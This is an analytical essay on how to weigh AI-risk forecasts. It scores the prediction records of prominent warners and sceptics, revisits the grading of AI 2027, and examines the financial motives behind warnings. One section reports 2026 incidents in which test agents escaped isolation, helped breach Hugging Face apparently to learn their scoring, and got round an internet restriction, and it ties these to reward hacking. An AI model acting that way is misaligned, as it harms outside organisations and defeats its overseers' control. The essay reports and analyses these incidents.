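Critics found a mistake in how the institute had summarised the first wave. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid anyway.

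The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report. The correction didn't fix the data, because some participants had probably misread the question in the same way, as one superforecaster admitted doing. Critics also objected that even the slowest option, "slow", included a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher. The institute replied that participants only had to choose the closest match.

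The mistake doesn't affect the 2% and 10%, which come from a separate question. But to combine those two figures into a single estimate, a reader has to decide how likely each kind of progress is, and can't use the 23% to do so.

### Averaging 3% and 0.38%

A listener who respects both of the tournament's groups might want to combine their estimates of extinction by 2100. At least they answered the same question, so she isn't averaging extinction with something else. The simple average is

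(3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.7%

She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% is odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.0309, and 0.38% is odds of about 0.0038. She multiplies the two and takes the square root:

√(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0108

which is a probability of about 1.1%.

The simple average makes sense if she thinks one group is right and the other wrong, and that each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are estimating the same thing and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean also gives her the same answer whether she combines the forecasts before or after accounting for that evidence.

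One very high estimate can inflate the simple average, as Yampolskiy's did, but very low estimates can pull the geometric mean down almost without limit. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the simple average would still be 1.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.02%. The geometric mean is therefore a good choice only if people who give such tiny figures can tell one in a million from one in a thousand.

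She could also pool all the individual forecasts and take the median, which worked well on the short-range questions. But superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one, so the result would depend heavily on how many of each the organisers recruited.

This arithmetic doesn't settle who is right. Hardly anyone in the tournament argued for 1.7% as a compromise, and the participants had months to move towards the middle if they thought the other side knew something they didn't. The listener also has to choose how much weight to give each group. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, both methods justify it with equal weights. For the estimate to fall below 1%, she would have to give the superforecasters more than 76% of the weight under the simple average, but 54% would be enough under the geometric mean. The accuracy check found too little difference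 between the groups to justify 76%, but it was far too small to show whether the weight should be 50% or 54%.

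## The prediction records of prominent warners and sceptics

Someone who has to choose between Hinton and LeCun would want to know how often each has been right about AI, and a panel's median doesn't help with that. A single wrong prediction proves little, because anyone who has talked about AI in public for ten years has said something foolish. Yet both sides often rely on one. Sceptics cite Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be redundant, and people who warn about AI risk cite LeCun's claim that a language model could never learn everyday physics.

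A fairer test would count a prediction only if it has a date, other people can check it, and we have it in the forecaster's own words, because opponents tend to exaggerate what they repeat. Misses would count as much as hits. The choice of cases also mustn't favour one side. That rule is the hardest to keep because nobody has a full list of what Hinton or Gary Marcus has predicted, and people mostly remember the spectacular failures.

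### Putting a number on accuracy

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. Each prediction is scored as the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average over all the predictions. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Suppose two people each make ten predictions, and seven of each person's ten come true. One of them said 90% every time, so her score is

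(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

The other said 70% every time, and his score is

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

They were right equally often, but she did no better than someone who answers 50% to everything, because she was far too sure of the three she got wrong.

Few of the famous predictions about AI came with a probability, so anyone scoring them usually has to convert words into probabilities. If "completely obvious" means 95%, a wrong prediction gets a Brier score of 0.90, but if the speaker was exaggerating and meant 70%, it gets 0.49.

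### Hinton and the radiologists

According to The New Republic, Hinton said in Toronto in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be 10 years". He told people to stop training radiologists immediately. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody pushed back.

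The five-year period ended in 2021 and the ten-year period in 2026. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

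These figures count against Hinton's advice, but they don't directly test his forecast, and Gans is right to separate the two. Hinton forecast how well software would perform, not how many radiologists would have jobs. Cheaper, faster scans can create more work for doctors even if a machine reads some of them very well. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in his second year of residency, objected in 2024 that deep learning still couldn't do what a radiologist does. By that standard, Hinton was plainly wrong about the five years. If he meant only that software would outdo people at spotting certain things in certain images, he may have been partly right, but he didn't name the images or the test, so nobody can check that claim.

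In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too quickly, but he thinks he had the direction right, since AI is making radiologists faster and more accurate. This is a fair account of his mistake but a little generous, because he also forecast a date, and his advice depended on it. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored him and began training in 2016 would have qualified just as his five-year forecast ran out, and joined a growing profession. The New Republic's writer knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

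A sceptic can fairly cite the radiology mistake against Hinton's fear that AI could cause extinction within ten years. But Hinton has also erred in the other direction. He used to think dangerous AI was 30 to 50 years away, and he now thinks it will arrive much sooner, so adding a few years to his dates won't reliably correct them. The radiology mistake does suggest that he understands the institutions that will use neural networks less well than he understands what the networks can learn, and an estimate of extinction risk depends on both.

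### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky's record looks much worse, at least in the part that people have examined. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects several of his forecasts and argues that people should be wary of deferring to him. Two of the forecasts gave dates and were wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would kill everyone by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010.

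Garfinkel also objected to Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in a sudden, local jump, without needing much computing power. A jump could still come, since the forecast had no date, but so far the forecast has done badly. Progress has taken enormous data centres, and several companies have stayed close to each other in capability.

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has long told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of somebody else. Weighing those forecasts as heavily as something he wrote at 40 would be harsh, but they do count, because he was extremely confident about extinction then too and was wrong about the technology.

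The forum debate that followed was mostly about how to treat Yudkowsky's views given this record. Few participants thought listeners should adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel's supporters wanted to give him less weight than more cautious, better-calibrated researchers. Others wanted to adjust for his overconfidence and take the rest of his worldview seriously, because he had noticed important problems before almost anyone else. The two policies are more compatible than they seem, since someone can read Yudkowsky to find out which dangers to think about and ask other people how likely they are.

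Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky published his "Death with Dignity" essay, which treated humanity's defeat as close to certain. In reflections he added to the post, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. He was right to doubt the claim, since a list of someone's wrong predictions doesn't show how accurate they are overall.

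At least one of Yudkowsky's later forecasts did better. In 2021 he and Christiano argued about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question is 0.71 (0.84²) and Christiano's is 0.85 (0.92²). Both scores are poor, but the result should double a listener's odds that Yudkowsky had the better model of AI progress on that point. This is only one question, though, and both men are warners, so it doesn't compare warners with sceptics.

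Eliezer Yudkowsky's central claim is the title of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim has no date attached, and it can't be proven wrong until somebody builds a superintelligence.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has the best-known record of successful predictions among people who warn about AI risk. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. In it, he correctly predicted that models would reason step by step, that companies would spend $100 million on training runs, and that the United States would restrict exports of chips to China.

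In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't materialise. Alexander isn't an independent judge, since he was introducing a new scenario that he and Kokotajlo had written together.

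Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of these events, so nobody can compute a Brier score. It is also hard to tell how surprising his story was at the time. If everyone who followed language models closely in 2021 expected roughly the same things, his success shows that he was well informed, not that he is unusually good at forecasting. But someone in that group could also have predicted a very different future, and he took the risk of publishing a prediction that people could check.

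Kokotajlo took a bigger risk with his next forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes AI systems that automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, considers it the most likely year but still expects that guess to be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that they thought it useful to spell out specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

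An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true about a month late. A reader pointed out that the scenario was published in April, so a month's delay meant progress was 20 to 25% slower than forecast. Predicting the next four months is also fairly easy.

In February 2026 the authors graded themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They worked out how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the individual results were:

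| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. A simple average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want that topic to dominate. Their choice is easier to trust because it gave them a less favourable result.

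METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the coding tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace on the published graph, because the graph contained an error. Critics can reasonably judge the forecast by the graph, since that is what readers saw.

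Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade in August to between 70% and 90%. They had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow, and this may account for part of the increase. They called the section in which China's government gathers the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 "more of a miss". They also acknowledged that their worst numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they wondered whether they had picked a bad survey to measure it.

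Their latest revision, from November, moves in the opposite direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had been around 2030.

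Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the 1.7 is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. People who warn about AI risk seldom present it as a miss, because the forecast erred toward too little alarm. It was still a miss, and it shows how little anyone should rely on the exact dates in the new forecast.

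The 1.7 estimate may also be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and if it was 1.3, the August model was not wrong. Anthropic had METR redact important evidence, as Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending could explain much of the acceleration.

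Ramez Naam thinks *AI 2027* fails a more important test, which is whether its task lengths match real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looked at records of how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. He found that models succeed 80% of the time only on nine-minute tasks at Google and, after he corrected the data, tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long.

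The authors can reply that they were forecasting METR's test, and that they warned of a gap between the test and real jobs, as Naam acknowledges. A 100-fold gap would also close after about seven doublings. Naam's better point is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would imply. If that continues, *AI 2027* will have been roughly right about test scores and revenue but badly wrong about the timing of its main event, AI taking over AI research.

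### LeCun and the table

In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed no text explained this. Within about two years, ChatGPT and similar models were answering questions of this kind correctly.

LeCun was wrong to claim that the information wasn't in the text at all, even if a correct answer isn't the same as understanding. His broader view that language models don't understand the physical world is too vague to score until he says which task they will fail and by when.

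He also gave a mathematical argument, in a talk in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were doomed without a major redesign. The algebra is correct, but models can notice a mistake and correct it. The systems that reached the Olympiad's gold standard wrote long chains of reasoning before they answered, which should have been hopeless if errors could only accumulate. A defender might call the extra training that taught them to reason this way a major redesign, although they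 still write one token at a time.

LeCun has since made a forecast that fits the rules better. In January 2025 he said that within five years (by January 2030) nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central component of an AI system.

### Marcus and the wall

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, opening with Hinton's prediction about radiologists. He argued that bigger models weren't getting better at what mattered most, such as truthfulness and reasoning, and that the field might already be running into the limits of scaling. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

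ChatGPT came out eight months after the 2022 headline, and GPT-4 four months after that. More than four years after the headline, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. Anyone who read the headline and expected progress to stall was badly misled.

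The essay has proved more accurate than its headline. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, as Marcus said they would. They also now write and run ordinary computer programs to get exact answers, a mixture of the kind he recommended. A good part of the improvement has come from methods other than making models bigger, such as training them by trial and error and letting them use more computation before answering. AI Futures Project's best guess in February, with wide uncertainty, was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. But Marcus wrote that the field "may" already be reaching limits, without saying what a limit would look like or when we would know, so supporters and critics have been able to argue ever since about whether it has hit a wall.

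His later predictions are more precise. At the start of 2025 he reviewed his predictions for 2024, which included seven to ten models about as good as GPT-4, no massive advance, and no robust solution to the problem of models making things up. He judged that they had held up, and they mostly had. The prediction of no massive advance is debatable, because OpenAI had just announced o3, a model with far higher scores in mathematics and coding.

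He predicted that in 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. The bet is on whether AI will manage eight of the ten by the end of 2027, so it will be a much better test than the essay.

Marcus's caution compared well with some other forecasts for that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, but none did.

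But Marcus's dismissals can be wrong too. In July 2025 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem. Mathematicians haven't fully verified it, but Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the proof is sound, McLau's prediction for 2025 was off by less than a year, which is a smaller error than Marcus's about what was possible at all.

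Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks this is the general pattern. He found that over 18 months most experts and forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd included his own misses. He had expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so sceptics who said the economy would carry on much as before have been right so far.

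### When the agents got out

The incidents of 2026 come closer to testing claims about danger. METR's August report on the July attack describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. According to its August report, OpenAI realised on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

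Warners see this as behaviour they predicted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four others, described reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Agents that attack another company to learn about their own scoring are doing something very similar. The paper gave no date, so its prediction breaks one of the rules, but it specified the kind of failure years before any system could have behaved this way.

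Sceptics blame bad engineering. LeCun points to leaky sandboxes, and the details partly support him, since OpenAI took days to notice and Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly. But sceptics were also wrong here, since Narayanan and Kapoor had trusted companies to take basic precautions.

Both readings can be true, which limits how much the incidents should change anyone's mind. Suppose a listener thinks incidents like these had a 60% chance of happening by 2026 if the warners are right about AI, and a 30% chance if the sceptics are, because careless companies have accidents anyway. The incidents should then double her odds that the warners are right rather than the sceptics. If she thinks such incidents were nearly as likely on the sceptics' view, her odds should hardly change.

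The warners also predicted more than this. They fear systems that pursue their own goals for a long time and resist people who try to stop them. METR describes agents preoccupied with a test, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. The September incident is somewhat harder for sceptics to explain, because OpenAI had good reason to tighten its controls over the summer before it. LeCun will look right if such escapes become rare as companies improve their security, but if they continue despite serious efforts, it will be much harder to call them totally preventable.

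### What survival would show

Forecasts of extinction will stay almost untestable. If people are still here in 2036, their survival will favour a forecast that gave extinction by then a 1% chance over one that gave it 10% by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90). Both forecasts would have excellent Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the same two forecasts were repeated every decade, it would take about 24 decades of survival to favour the lower one by ten to one.

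An accurate record of forecasting AI progress doesn't show that a warner or sceptic is right about whether AI is dangerous. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score since 2021 and still expect engineers to keep the systems under control. One reader pointed out in a comment that *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* could rigorously grade its authors' claims about benchmarks and revenue, but had no way to grade their claims about whether a model is aligned.

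They may even have been too hopeful in one of their few checkable claims about safety. They wrote that by late 2025 models in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". They list this as a possible counterexample, although users had provoked some of the behaviour.

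In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. People immediately asked what he meant. In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Lifland also wrote only that this "might" happen, without giving a probability. Unless he says what would count as losing control, his critics and supporters will be able to disagree in November 2027 about whether it has happened.

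## Money, careers and motives

Because prediction records settle so little, people ask what a speaker stands to gain instead. The usual insult, "grifter", lumps together accusations that need different evidence and could each be true of some people who warn about AI but not others. A company may talk about danger to advertise its product, or to get rules that shut out its rivals. Donors may have paid for a field of research that agrees with them. Someone who resigns in protest may be hoping for a book deal.

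Motives matter because they can make a person raise the alarm when there is nothing to be alarmed about. Take a listener who gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, which is odds of 2 to 98. She hears a warning from someone who would be five times as likely to give it if the danger were real. The odds rise to 10 to 98, so her new estimate is

10 ÷ (10 + 98) ≈ 9%

If the speaker would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate stays at 2%.

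Most people with something to gain fall somewhere between honesty and self-interest. Perhaps an honest speaker would warn 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A speaker who follows his interests half the time, and always warns when he does, would warn 75% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. His warning would raise a listener's estimate of the danger only from 2% to 2.7%. These numbers are invented, but a motive that acts only some of the time generally removes most of a warning's value, because it adds many false alarms where there would have been few.

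### Does danger sell?

In a fairly careful piece for GZERO Media, Ian Bremmer argues that AI leaders exaggerate real risks, some subconsciously and others strategically, because a product that sounds all-powerful excites investors before a share sale. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic of promoting a "commercially useful version" of doom, but grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

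Warning about a model's dangers has brought an AI company publicity before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, the decision got the model far more press than the quality of its writing, which was rather clumsy, would have justified. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

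But some warnings work better as marketing than others. If a company says its model finds security holes that human experts miss, banks will want to buy it. Hubinger said that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which gives customers little reason to buy its products. Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology that such warnings were "a massive failure" if they were marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres just when the companies need to grow.

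Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger is an obvious exception. Discouraging employees would be strange if the warnings were advertising, but a company might want its chief executive to talk about danger while everyone else keeps quiet. Mowshowitz's point is therefore better evidence that the employees' posts aren't advertising than that Amodei's essays aren't.

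Anthropic's share sale is a rough test of the hype theory, which predicts that headlines about extinction would raise the company's price. In early October, a month after Coxon's post, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, about the same as the figure circulating before he resigned. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, they cut their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The month of headlines doesn't seem to have moved the price much in either direction. We can't know what buyers would have offered without the headlines, but there is no sign of a windfall.

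OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory even less well. According to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Altman told Fortune in September that selling shares in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes acknowledges that he may only have made official a delay he had already planned. Even so, a company that was talking up danger to sell shares would have tried to sell them while its warnings were getting attention.

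### Baptists and bootleggers

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established firms from competitors. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that bans on selling alcohol benefited both Baptists, who thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers, who made money by selling it illegally. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of the argument, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear disaster and the bootleggers take advantage of the hysteria. Andreessen's bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government approved a few sellers of AI and kept out start-ups and free, open models.

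This theory is better than most accusations of grift because it assumes that very few people are lying. Sincere people can campaign for a rule that makes somebody else rich. The theory also implies that the sincerity of people like Coxon is irrelevant to whether the rule is good.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with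 the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The text of SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had endorsed, is better evidence than either side's description of it. The law requires AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but its main duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Almost every start-up is exempt, so the law would do little to hold them back. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can reply that the paperwork is trivial for Anthropic but a real burden for a rival that has just passed the threshold.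 That is true, but it is a much smaller complaint than the one Sacks made.

Anthropic's dispute with Washington is also hard to reconcile with a plan to capture its regulator and become one of the government's few approved suppliers, because the company could have avoided the dispute by accepting the military's terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

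The call for pacing is more suspicious because, if every leading company has to slow down, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its next models. A sincere company trapped in a race would write that, but so would one that wanted to hold its rivals back. Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic too, but that doesn't rule out self-interest, because companies in a cartel also accept limits on themselves.

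Bremmer suggests that the companies also want a slowdown because they are short of money and data centres. Breakthrough Journal mentions a similar theory, that they want to escape the vast spending the race demands. Anthropic's accounts don't fit either theory well. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion of it. It has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of those contracts, so it would still have to pay for them during a slowdown.

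Companies could still capture future safety rules. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, such rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. This is plausible because regulators depend on the companies for most of what they know about the newest models. Someone can worry about capture without believing that the danger from AI is invented.

### Were they worried before they had companies?

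Alexander wrote the fullest reply to these charges in October 2026. He says all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false" because experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The share sale and the quarrel with Washington lend a good deal of support to the last reason, at least as it applies to the cruder plots.

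His claim about outside experts is a little too strong. The AI Impacts survey, Hinton and Bengio show that many people without shares in an AI company are seriously worried, but not that academics are as worried as Anthropic's staff, whom the survey hardly reaches. He could have added that researchers in the same series of surveys already gave a median 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so its marketing can't explain their answer.

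Alexander's argument from Amodei's history is stronger. Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry when he debated superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about whether competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win.

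That was nine years before *We Must Pace the Frontier* made much the same proposal. We have only Hedley's recollection of the meeting, but if it is accurate, Amodei's side was pushing coordination on a company whose president couldn't see how it would help the business. Altman's record also partly fits, since he wrote in early 2015, some months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

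These dates rule out the idea that Amodei made up the fear to sell Claude, but they don't rule out a subtler effect of money on his beliefs. He and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at $83 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That gives him a strong reason to believe both that the danger is grave and that a careful company like his should keep building. Listeners should be much more wary of his confidence that Anthropic's participation makes things better than of his fear, because only the fear predates his fortune.

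### Who paid for the field

Critics charge that rich people who already believed in the danger paid for the research that confirms it. This can happen without bribery or dishonesty, because a donor who funds only the applicants he finds sensible will end up with a field full of people who agree with him.

Some of the money came from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and also led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. These two roles conflict, since the pause that the institute called for in 2023 would have stopped Anthropic's main line of work.

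The donors can't have created the conclusion, though, because it predates their donations. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Bengio had been warning the public for two years before his nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with support from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The donors are, however, responsible for most of the field's size. A count of safety researchers, institutes or reports is therefore a better measure of funding than of how many people would have reached the same view without it.

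The charge will probably get stronger. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to spend part of their new wealth on political campaigns for AI safety, and complains that only a handful of advocacy groups, with a narrow set of tactics, are ready to take the money. Anthropic's founders have also made a generous pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, though at the listing price this would still leave them an average of about $4 billion each. An advocacy group that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares will have a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does.

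### What three people gave up

Andreessen extended his theory to individuals, writing that AI safety experts are paid to be doomers. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about the guilt-ridden physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Kantrowitz more gently says that speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblower and can lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but he adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning.

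People who warn about AI risk often answer by pointing to what people have sacrificed. A sacrifice is a costly signal, an act that requires giving up so much that someone who didn't believe the warnings would be unlikely to do it. The three usual examples differ a lot in how much people gave up and how well we know the amount.

Hinton gave up the least money. He was 75 when he left Google, and said his age was one of his reasons. He could afford to leave because Google had bought his small company for $44 million ten years earlier. Nobody has published a figure for any pay or shares he lost. Von Neumann's jibe applies to him more than to most people, since it flatters an inventor to think his invention could end the world. But Hinton was already one of the most famous computer scientists, and saying that he partly regretted his life's work was unlikely to protect his reputation.

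Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, though he could have lost shares he had already earned. Alexander puts their value at $2 million, while Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they were worth roughly $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat within weeks, after a public outcry, so he seems to have kept the shares. His decision is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he made it.

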